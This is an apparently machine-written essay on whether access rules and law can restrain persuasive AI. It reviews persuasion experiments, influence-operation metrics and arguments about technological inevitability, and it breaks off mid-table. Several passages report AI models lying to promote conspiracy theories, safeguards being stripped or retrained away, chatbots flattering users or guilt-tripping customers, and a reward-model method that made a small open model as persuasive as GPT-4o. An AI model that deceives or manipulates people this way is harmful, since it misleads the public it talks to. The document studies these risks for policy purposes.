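# Persuasive AI and the limits of restriction: can access rules and law prevent harmful use once the capability is known to exist?

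## Persuasive AI models and the ways to restrict them

Persuasive AI models are language models that people use, or specially train, to change what others believe or do. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words come next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Experiments since 2024 have shown that a few minutes of conversation with a language model can change people's opinions on politics, health and conspiracy theories. The researchers have also published much about their methods.

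One response is to restrict access, meaning to limit who may use a model, or for what, through rules or technical measures. Once it is widely known that AI can persuade, and roughly how to make it do so, a restriction might still stop some people outright. It might only delay them for the length of the diffusion lag, which is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. Or it might cause displacement, where a blocked user switches to another model or method instead of giving up. Which outcome occurs depends a great deal on who the user is and on where the restriction applies between the model's development and its output reaching an audience.

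### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Researchers use the words "persuasion", "manipulation" and "deception" in different ways. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on the subject, gives a fairly standard set of definitions. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist, which rules out coercion. Rational persuasion does this openly, with reasons and evidence. Manipulation does it covertly, by exploiting weak points in how the person decides. Deception is manipulation that works by planting a false belief. For example, a chatbot persuades rationally if it lays out the trial results for a vaccine, manipulates if it covertly plays on a parent's guilt, and deceives if it makes up a trial.

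The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses different categories. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) treats persuasion and deception as separate capabilities that often occur together. She adds a capability she calls relationship-seeking, in which a model's replies encourage the user to treat it as a social partner.

The line between persuasion and manipulation is disputed, partly because honest and dishonest arguments often contain the same sentences. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as an example, and accept that there may be "no bright line" at all. People also usually call someone a manipulator because of what that person was trying to do, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model tries to do anything. *Artificial Influence* (2023) therefore does not require intent, and defines AI persuasion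 as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. By that definition, Google's chatbot LaMDA persuaded Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, that it was sentient, even though Google did not intend it to.

The distinction matters in practice because a rule that forbids manipulation but permits persuasion works only if someone can tell the two apart in a transcript.

### How a model learns to persuade, and who controls it

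Developers first train a language model on hundreds of billions of words or more. The training adjusts a very long list of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Some of the training text was written to persuade, so the model also learns argument, rhetoric and emotional appeal.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In one common method, the model produces candidate replies, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and training adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score usually reflects something like helpfulness, but a developer who wants a persuasive model can have the reward model score each reply by how far it is likely to shift the listener's opinion. Gausen reports that post-training made small open models as persuasive as the most advanced models.

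An easier way to get persuasive text from a model is to ask for it. Jones and Bergen note that a model can produce such text because its training data contained it, because its developer rewarded persuasion, or because a user told it to persuade. A ban on training models to persuade affects only the developer's rewards. Users can still instruct a general-purpose model to persuade, and that is enough for quite large effects.

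Who can interfere with a model's use depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can monitor users, refuse requests and ban accounts. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open-source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that many releases withhold the training data or the full code. The weights matter for restriction because anyone who has them can cheaply retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Licence terms offer little help. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military users allegedly used its models anyway.

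A self-hosted model runs on machines the user owns or rents, where the developer can't see how it is used. Most self-hosters use open-weight models, but a company can also offer an open-weight model as a hosted service and enforce rules on its use, as it would for any other hosted model. A government that trains its own model can self-host it without releasing the weights.

### One skill, two uses

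A capability is dual-use when it can serve both good and harmful ends. The best-known example in this field began with a beneficial use. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it, and their evidence for it, in their own words. The researchers gave each description to GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, and instructed it to talk the person out of the belief. A control group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic. The conversations had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes.

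Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 20% after people discussed their theory with an AI model, and the drop was still there two months later. Influential theories had held that such beliefs meet psychological needs and so resist facts. The persuasion effect is the difference in average opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who talked with the model and a control group. It does not measure the share of people who changed their minds. The effect was 16.8 points in the first of the two main studies and 12.3 in the second. In the first study, about 27% of those who discussed their theory with the model ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

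These figures come from the original paper, whose data have since been corrected, though the finding still appears to hold. In June 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to the paper, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which describes inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public dataset. The corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, followed in September with 2,044 participants in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and the effect was still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

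Later work mostly extended this finding. *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways across 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect holds even when people think the AI is human. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) ran a harder test, on theories so new that nobody had yet gathered the evidence against them. Its experiments took place within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about 7 points relative to the control group in both cases, and the conversations also reduced it more than a static list of the known facts did. After the Trump shooting, when almost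 nothing was public about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on arguing for caution when little is known. It is less clear whether the conversations protect people against later conspiracy theories. The follow-up to the Trump experiment suggested that they did, but the follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no significant effect on belief in conspiracies about a later shooting.

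A health agency could put this to use. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, report the same kind of effect for conspiracy theories about health, and *Generative AI and health misinformation* cites early studies in which chatbot conversations improved confidence in vaccines more than static information did.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured what a covert propagandist could do. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told a model to argue either for or against it, with permission to lie. When the model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief fell by 12.1 points after it argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 after it argued in favour. The study had no control group, so these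 figures are changes from before to after. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, was about as persuasive as the version without them in both directions.

A ban on persuasive AI would therefore block its use for debunking as well as for propaganda. A narrower restriction can separate the two to some extent. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect on belief when promoting conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them stayed at about 11 points. Of the four newer models they also tested, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and its users' belief fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to raise it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and belief rose by between 16 and 23 points.

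An instruction to be truthful is part of the operator's prompt, so a propagandist will leave it out. A refusal built into the model is harder to remove, but someone with the weights can train it away. The remaining 4.6 points came largely from true statements arranged to suggest something false. This is the same selective use of facts that makes manipulation hard to define, and a filter that checked each claim separately would let most of these statements through.

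The symmetry is incomplete, however, because people seem to be more careful about what they pass on than about what they privately believe. In the last of these experiments, participants also wrote mock social media posts. After the debunking conversations, the share willing to post in favour of the conspiracy fell by 24 percentage points. After conversations promoting it, that share rose by only 4 to 9 points with the three compliant models, and none of those increases was statistically significant.

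### Where a restriction can act

There are six points between the laboratory and the public at which someone can intervene.

1. **Research and publication.** Researchers can withhold a method, and journals can decline to print it. This works only beforehand. Costello, Pennycook and Rand published the full prompts they gave the model, and no one can withdraw the knowledge that the approach works.
2. **Training.** A developer can choose not to reward persuasiveness, or a law can forbid it to. Ordinary text still teaches the model a good deal of the skill.
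3. **Release of weights.** The developer makes this decision once and cannot reverse it.
4. **Access to a hosted model.** The provider can check who its customers are, refuse requests and close accounts, but only on its own servers. A determined user can go elsewhere.
5. **Use.** A law can forbid a given act, such as running undisclosed political chatbots, whichever model the person uses. That covers self-hosted models on paper. In practice an enforcer has to find the person first.
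6. **Distribution to an audience.** Social media companies can remove fake accounts, and journalists can check a story before they repeat it. It makes no difference here which model wrote the text, or whether a model wrote it at all.

A restriction on research, training or release affects health agencies and propagandists alike, because they differ only in what they say, to whom, and whether they admit to being behind it. Those differences become visible only later, when it may be too late to restrict the capability. *Artificial Influence* also warns that if a ban keeps commercial companies away from persuasive AI, persuasive power may shift towards states and criminals. The paper considers prohibition, labelling of AI agents, truthful AI and legal remedies, and concludes that none of them is airtight.

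### Measuring how far an operation spreads

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. The usual way to assess one comes from *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020). Investigators who find a live operation can rarely measure whether it has changed anyone's mind, so Nimmo proposed that they instead track how far its message has visibly spread from where the operators planted it. Each jump to a new community, platform or medium is a "breakout".

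| Category | What has happened | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | The message stays in one community on one platform | A Polish Twitter operation of 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | It reaches several communities on one platform, or sits on several platforms without spreading | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese spam network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
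| Three | It spreads through several communities on several platforms | The Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories before the press covered them |
| Four | Mainstream media pick it up | A false story about Qatar and the World Cup, planted by an Iranian operation, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group "fake" |
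| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or carries a call for violence | The Russian hack of the Democratic National Committee in 2016, after which senior officials resigned |

A category describes an operation at one moment, and the operation can later move to a higher or lower one. A high category also does not prove that an operation worked. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts, called two opposing rallies in Houston and invited one side to bring guns. That put the operation in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen protesters came, and about 60 people turned out against them.

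A propagandist has to reach people and change their opinions. The experiments measure how far opinion moves among people who have already agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas Nimmo's scale measures whether a message reaches anyone.

The scale is also less suited to conversational AI than it was to the fake accounts of 2016, because it measures how messages spread. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it fits poorly when operators build relationships and settle into a community. The paper quotes the AI company Anthropic, which called for additional measures in April 2025 after finding such an operation on its own service. A chatbot that held private conversations with a hundred thousand voters on one platform would stay in Category One if none of them shared its messages, however much it had changed their views.

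## The argument that a feasible capability will be built and used

People who think restrictions on persuasive AI are pointless often start from the fact that it is possible. Once everyone knows that a machine can change minds, they reason, somebody will make one and somebody will abuse it, whatever the rules say. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. It is feasible to make an AI model that shifts people's opinions.
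2. Many people know this.
3. Many people and organisations want such a model.
4. Nobody can stop all of them.
5. So someone will build one.
6. So someone will misuse it.
7. So restricting persuasive AI is futile.

The steps of the argument up to the first misuse are fairly plausible, and some have already happened. An ordinary commercial chatbot will argue for a conspiracy theory if the user tells it to, and researchers have made small downloadable models persuasive as well. The conclusion that restriction is futile is much weaker. It would follow only if restriction left the amount of harm unchanged, and none of the earlier steps concern the amount of harm. Even if a first misuse is close to certain, its timing, the number of later misuses and the damage they do are still uncertain.

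### What people learn from knowing that something is possible

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) put the idea behind the early steps in its most general form in *The Future of Humanity*. His "Technological Completion Conjecture" is that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. He reasons that neglect only delays a capability, because even if nobody funds the direct route to it, general progress in tools and understanding will eventually make that route achievable with very little effort.

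Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of work. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while research continues elsewhere. Neither exception applies to persuasive AI, which already exists. But the conjecture concerns the long run, so it is compatible with a delay of one year or two centuries. Bostrom also points out that gaining a capability does not mean people will use it in any particular way, or at all. The conjecture therefore supports the claim that someone will build the technology, but not the later steps in the argument.

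Whether a restriction can delay would-be builders depends partly on what they still need to find out. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguishes several ways true information can help someone do harm. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a capable developer can work those out. Sometimes merely demonstrating that something can be done makes others more likely to succeed at it. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a powerful option that was already public, since an adversary with countless ways to do harm has to search for the effective ones.

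Persuasive AI involves all three kinds of hazard. The weights of a model tuned for persuasion are a data hazard, the finding that a few minutes of chat can change opinions is an idea hazard, and a newspaper headline about that finding is an attention hazard. A restriction can still keep the weights private after the idea is known, but it can also backfire. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

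Writing in the early years of the Cold War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already some fifty per cent of the way to it. He thought the one secret about the atomic bomb that the United States might have kept was that such a bomb was possible, and that it gave this secret away to everybody. He had also seen secrecy fail to prevent rediscovery. During the war, an equation he had helped to solve came up in three military projects whose teams could not talk to one another. Each team had to discover the solution for itself, which delayed his own side by at least six months.

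The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb four years after the war. This is not a clean test of Wiener's view, because the Soviets had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the original. However, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) reports that the Soviet effort would have succeeded within another year or two without espionage. On that estimate, the stolen details saved much less than half the work.

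Yet more than seventy years after Hiroshima, as Bostrom also notes, only nine states had nuclear weapons. Everyone knows that a bomb is possible, but most countries and all terrorist groups still lack one, in part because it takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. A capability spreads quickly once people know it is feasible only if the other ingredients are easy to get, as they mostly are for a persuasive model.

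### Who wants persuasive AI

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes looked at the demand for persuasion. She put spending on digital advertising at roughly $400 billion in 2020 and worldwide spending on propaganda at perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year, though she had found no estimate for propaganda that seemed reliable. She also expected demand from religious and political movements, which want to spread their beliefs and keep members from abandoning them, but gave no figure for it.

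Persuasion also suits the way developers train models, because feedback is cheap. A company can show people two versions of an advertisement and compare the results, or pay people to chat with a model and then ask what they think. Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. A developer might also create a persuasive model by accident. If a company trains a model on customers' ratings, and customers prefer answers that flatter their views, the model will learn to give those answers. Replika, a company that sells AI companions, had already used guilt-tripping to bring customers back.

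Barnes questioned how much of this demand would lead to working technology. Few organisations are good at developing advanced machine learning, even in rich industries. The pharmaceutical industry is enormous, but the AI company DeepMind built AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Propagandists may spend little. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind the Houston rallies of 2016, reportedly spent $1.25 million a month on disinformation around that year's American election, a sum Barnes thought very small. Propagandists can also be slow to adopt new tools. Workers for the Chinese Communist Party wrote an estimated 500 million social media posts to improve its image. This work seems well suited to automation, but a study of data from 2016 found that the Chinese state was not automating its propaganda.

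She was also unsure that the technology would work. Political canvassing had shown very small effects, and our ancestors had good reason to evolve some resistance to manipulation by strangers. She gave a 15% chance that about $100 million of dedicated effort could produce "highly competent" persuasion at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. To meet that standard, a system had to lead half of the people who talked to it to trust it above their other sources of information for days, even though they had been warned that it might lie. She gave 30% each for AI companions and AI assistants that win influence over months of use, and called these "very made-up numbers".

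Later evidence has removed some of these doubts. Short conversations do shift opinions, and a propagandist who can instruct a general-purpose model no longer needs a team of machine-learning experts. But the experiments measured changes of opinion on a single question, which are much easier to achieve than general trust. Barnes's spending figures show a very large demand for persuasion, but they don't measure the demand for harmful persuasion, since most advertisers want to sell things under their own names and would have little use for a covert political chatbot.

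### The arithmetic of many actors

Bostrom uses a thought experiment about "easy nukes" to explain why it is so hard to stop everyone when many actors have both the means and some motive. He imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. A government that learned of this might ban nuclear physics, but students would guess the reason for the ban, employees would let the secret slip, and scientists abroad would discover it for themselves. Millions of people would then be able to build a bomb, and a few of them would want to, even if the chance that any one person would do it is tiny.

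A short calculation shows how this works. Let n be the number of actors who could misuse a persuasive model, and let p be the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. Assume that they decide independently. Each actor refrains with probability 1 − p, so all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one misuse in the year is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 actors each have an independent 2% chance of misusing the model. The chance that at least one of them will is 64%. If a restriction cuts the number of actors to ten, that chance falls to 18%.

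| | 50 actors | 10 actors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one misuse within 1 year | 64% | 18% |
| Within 5 years | 99% | 64% |
| Within 10 years | over 99.9% | 87% |
| Average number of misuses in 10 years | 10 | 2 |

With ten actors, it takes five years to reach the level of risk that fifty actors reach in one. The restriction delays misuse but doesn't rule it out, and the probability that a misuse will ever happen is nearly the same in both columns. The argument for futility is right in that sense. But the average number of misuses, shown in the bottom row, is five times lower with the restriction over any period.

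Which row matters depends on the harm. If a single misuse can destroy a city, it makes sense to worry about the chance of at least one. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk from such technologies by perhaps 5 or 10%, because a new weapon might require hundreds of willing people to devastate civilisation, or only one. The harm from propaganda usually builds up with the number of operations and the number of people they reach, so halving the operations should remove roughly half the harm. The reduction could be smaller if the remaining operations take over the audience, and a single operation in a very close election could do more damage than a hundred others.

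Bostrom has a separate category for technologies that give a great many people an incentive to do a little damage each. His example is a more severe version of global warming. Persuasive AI fits this category better than that of the easy bomb, since most of its likely users would have ordinary commercial or political motives. However, no experiment with chatbots suggests harm on the scale of his threshold for the "devastation of civilisation", which is the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

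### Where the calculation goes wrong

The formula assumes that the actors decide independently, and they often won't. If all fifty respond to the same events, they might all misuse the model in one year out of fifty and not at all in the other forty-nine. Each actor would still have a 2% chance of misusing it in any year, and the average would still be one misuse a year, but the chance of at least one misuse in a given year would be 2% instead of 64%. Real actors fall between full independence and this perfect correlation. An election or a war gives many of them a motive at the same time, and the release of a capable open-weight model gives many of them the means.

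It also assumes that everyone is equally likely to misuse the model. This matters more, because a restriction does not stop people at random. If ten of the fifty are determined, with an 8% chance each, and the other forty are casual, with a 0.5% chance each, the average is still 2% and the chance of at least one misuse in a year is still 64%. Stopping all forty casual actors reduces that chance only to 57%, while stopping the ten determined ones reduces it to 18%. Both restrictions would look respectable in a count of blocked users, but the one that stops casual actors is easier to design and does little to reduce the chance of at least one misuse.

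Finally, n and p change over time. As a capability gets cheaper, more people can use it. If ten actors become twenty in the second year and forty in the third, the chance of at least one misuse over the three years is 76%, compared with 45% if the number had stayed at ten. n and p can also fall, for instance if platforms get better at finding fake accounts and operators give up.

Bostrom supplies much of the material for the argument that restriction is futile, but he rejects its conclusion. Although he calls censorship a stopgap at best, he argues that the order in which technologies arrive matters even if every possible technology is bound to be developed. He wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones where possible. If they cannot, he wants them to follow soon after, and thinks it can still help to "buy a little time". Barnes expected a great deal of demand, but still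 listed a ban on manipulative uses among the useful steps an AI company could take.

### Technologies that people have left alone

There is also historical evidence against inevitability. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project collects cases in which an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of downsides that would not directly affect that actor.

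AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three cases. The largest is geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. By limiting global warming, it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at about a thousandth of that cost. No country has done it, and opposition from climate scientists and activists has effectively prevented even the research. Nuclear power has been only partly held back. Italy banned it, and safety oversight in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. The first one for covid took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual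 route.

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) gives a longer list, which includes human cloning and the genetic modification of people. Countries have largely avoided both without any explicit agreement, although either might make a country more competitive. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Grace adds that progress is often slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing around 300,000 Americans a year. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

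These examples refute the claim that people always build whatever is feasible and valuable. They are weaker evidence that people can resist a strong temptation, because it is unclear who was tempted. Everyone would share the benefits of a cooler planet or cleaner air, so no company could have captured them. AI Impacts regards this as the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. A list of restrained technologies also cannot show how common restraint is, and some of those technologies may turn out to have only been delayed.

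The ban on biological weapons is a harder test, since it involved states with serious military motives. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly violated it on a large scale. The political scientist Robert Trager nevertheless thinks the treaty worked to a considerable extent. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), he notes that only one state, Syria, had recently claimed to have biological weapons, and that scientists could not admit to working on them. He concedes that nobody can be sure what would have happened without the treaty. It also helped that some powerful countries thought these weapons less effective than others they already had.

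The Soviet programme shows that the ban on biological weapons did not stop every state, but the ban probably did a lot of good if the number of states with these weapons matters. It is a mistake to call a restriction worthless because it does not stop everyone. Grace writes that "things in the real world often come down to actual finite quantities", and she identifies the same mistake in arguments about AI, where people treat any pressure as irresistible and any rule with a gap in it as useless.

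### Does persuasive AI share the features that made restraint work?

AI is harder to restrict than nuclear technology in several respects. Inspectors can see a nuclear power station long before it is finished. The purpose of a large data centre is harder to identify because, as AI Impacts points out, one training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Someone tuning a small model on a rented machine is even harder to notice. AI also has no equivalent of enriched uranium to guard, and Trager observes that software spreads easily through copying, though he still sees some opportunities to restrict it.

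A taboo on persuasive AI research would also come late. The taboo on geoengineering research held while the field was small, and broke when the editor of a major climate journal defied it. Within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Research on persuasive AI is well past that point. Restrictions on nuclear power kept it from improving, because builders who completed fewer plants learned less about how to make them cheap. A ban on using persuasive models would not have the same effect, because companies improve language models for many other reasons, and the models get better at arguing as their other abilities improve. A ban could at most deprive developers of data on what changes people's minds in real campaigns.

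The gains from persuasion go directly to the persuader. An advertiser gets the sale and a party gets the votes, so the temptation is stronger than in the geoengineering case. Governments are tempted too. Trager's general rule is that arms control "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful", and many of the states that would have to negotiate a treaty on AI propaganda already produce propaganda. He suggests that for some weapons it may be more realistic to let a few states keep the technology and rely on them to deny it to others, as with nuclear weapons. That approach seems poorly suited to persuasive AI that people can download.

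Social norms are more promising. AI Impacts found that they were a strong influence in all three of its cases, especially when enforceable rules backed them up. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would have risked its existence. A political party, an advertising agency or an AI company would also risk its reputation if it secretly ran chatbots to manipulate voters. The norm would have to be against the secrecy or the lying, because campaigning and advertising are respectable and persuasion itself will not become taboo. The norm would also do little to restrain an intelligence service that expects to stay hidden. AI Impacts cites the Soviet weapons programme as an example of what governments do when they think they can get away with it.

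Imperfect restraint would help more with persuasive AI than with the kind of AI that worries AI Impacts most. A single very powerful system might endanger the whole world, and if so, even a norm as successful as the one around nuclear power would not be enough. With persuasive AI, a norm that most people follow most of the time would prevent most of the harm those people would otherwise do. The historical cases suggest that such a norm could restrain organisations with reputations to protect, but would have much less effect on covert operators and states.

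### When the prediction makes itself true

Another reply to the argument is that believing it helps make it true. A company that expects its rivals to build persuasive models whatever happens will see no point in holding back, since it would lose customers and prevent nothing. If every company thinks this way, they all build the models, and each can point to the others as proof that it was right. In the formula, the belief raises both the number of actors and the chance that each acts. It can also weaken the rules, because a government that thinks a law is futile is unlikely to spend much on enforcing it.

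The Manhattan Project shows how this can happen. Many of its scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but Bostrom notes that they carried on after Germany's defeat. In his work on information hazards, he adds that a country already far ahead in military technology may harm itself by racing further, because its discoveries leak to its rivals and everyone gets more destructive weapons sooner.

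Social expectations can also hold people back. Grace points out that hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even people who find them more beautiful than modern ones, only because it is not done. If campaign managers came to believe that no serious campaign uses covert chatbots, many would avoid them without checking the law.

This reply works only for people who would hold back if others did, such as AI companies under competitive pressure and parties that fear being outdone by their opponents. It does not apply to a propagandist who would gain from a persuasive model whether or not anyone else had one. The opposite belief, that a ban will work, is also dangerous because it gives the public less reason to prepare for operators who ignore the ban.

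## What experiments have shown and what it takes to repeat them

The largest experiments on political persuasion by AI took place in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe them in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Their most important result for restriction is that a small open-weight model became as persuasive as GPT-4o, a leading hosted model of the time. How much this weakens the case for restrictions depends on what the researchers needed to achieve it.

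### Three experiments with 19 models

The researchers recruited adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people. Each participant rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, chatted with a language model instructed to argue for that opinion, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The 707 opinions covered subjects such as healthcare, housing and immigration, and were balanced between left and right. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, over about nine minutes.

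The participants were not a representative sample of the British public. Reweighting the results to match the census on age, sex and education made little difference, but it can't correct for the fact that everyone had signed up to take paid surveys.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had posted a preprint with the same title and main results in July. In its abstract, they described the results as "contrary to popular concerns" about model size and personalisation. They dropped that phrase from the published abstract, where they say that model size and personalisation both had an effect, but a smaller one than training and prompting.

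### Size, training and prompts

Larger models were more persuasive. The researchers measured size by compute, the number of calculations in a model's initial training, and found that each tenfold increase added 1.59 points to the persuasion effect. At that rate, each further point requires roughly four times the compute, and using a hundred times the compute of the leading models of early 2025 would add only 3.19 points. The smallest model tested, with half a billion weights, moved opinion by 1.2 points.

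Post-training could matter more than size. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two were the same size. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which they believe were considerably larger. Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, the researchers found no reliable link between compute and persuasion. OpenAI has not explained what it changed between the two versions, so outsiders cannot copy the change. A rule that restricted models by training compute would have treated both versions alike.

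The researchers also varied the model's instructions. The effect was 8.34 points when they simply told the model to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.60 when they told it to use plenty of facts and evidence. Storytelling made no difference. The model was less persuasive when it appealed to the listener's moral values or used "deep canvassing", which means drawing out the listener's views before arguing. Political campaigners admire both techniques.

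Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. In some versions, the model knew only the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it. In others, the training also used details such as age, education and party. The small gain suggests that people respond to arguments in much the same way, so choosing a different argument for each person adds little. Laws that stop campaigns from profiling voters would therefore probably make a chatbot only slightly less persuasive, though they may be desirable for other reasons.

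### Why facts persuade, and whether they are true

The researchers used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in the conversations, 466,769 in all, to find out why some were more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion between experimental conditions.

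*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a later contest between AI and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage comes from the volume of its text. The test does not isolate the effect of the factual claims, because the slower AI was also less enjoyable to talk to.

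In a large experiment reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) told seven newer hosted models to use facts, an instruction that had worked in Britain, and found no overall benefit. The instruction made the Claude models and Grok 4 more persuasive but roughly halved the effect of GPT-5. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but those that urged the listener to do something, such as sign a petition, were more persuasive. Someone who copied the instruction without testing it could therefore end up with a less persuasive chatbot.

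The researchers' automated fact-checker, whose ratings largely agreed with those of professionals, judged 81% of the claims in the British experiments accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate overall than its less persuasive predecessor.

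It is unclear whether the false claims themselves persuaded anyone. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, which suggests that the errors are a by-product of making so many claims. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. In the contest with debaters, listeners could barely tell true claims from false ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. Costello and colleagues, by contrast, found that a model limited to accurate arguments lost most of its power to promote conspiracy theories. This is probably because ordinary political opinions have enough facts in their favour to be argued without lies, while most conspiracy theories have very few. If so, a rule against false claims would hinder a conspiracy theorist much more than a party campaigning on tax.

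The *Science* paper also estimates what someone could achieve by combining everything that worked. The researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations whose features predicted the most persuasion, then measured the effect in them. The effect averaged 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed with the opinion. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

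### How a small model drew level with GPT-4o

The researchers tested two ways of training models to persuade, both on Meta's open-weight Llama models. First they trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made the models more accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

The other method used a reward model. The researchers tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade people, so that it could predict how far a listener's opinion would move. In new conversations, the Llama model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 5.93 points to 8.97. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 8.55 points in the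 same experiment, a difference within the margin of error.

The table compares this with other models. Its rows come from different experiments within the study, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

| Model | Weights | Effect without reward model | Effect with reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 0.5 billion weights | Open | 1.2 | Not tested |
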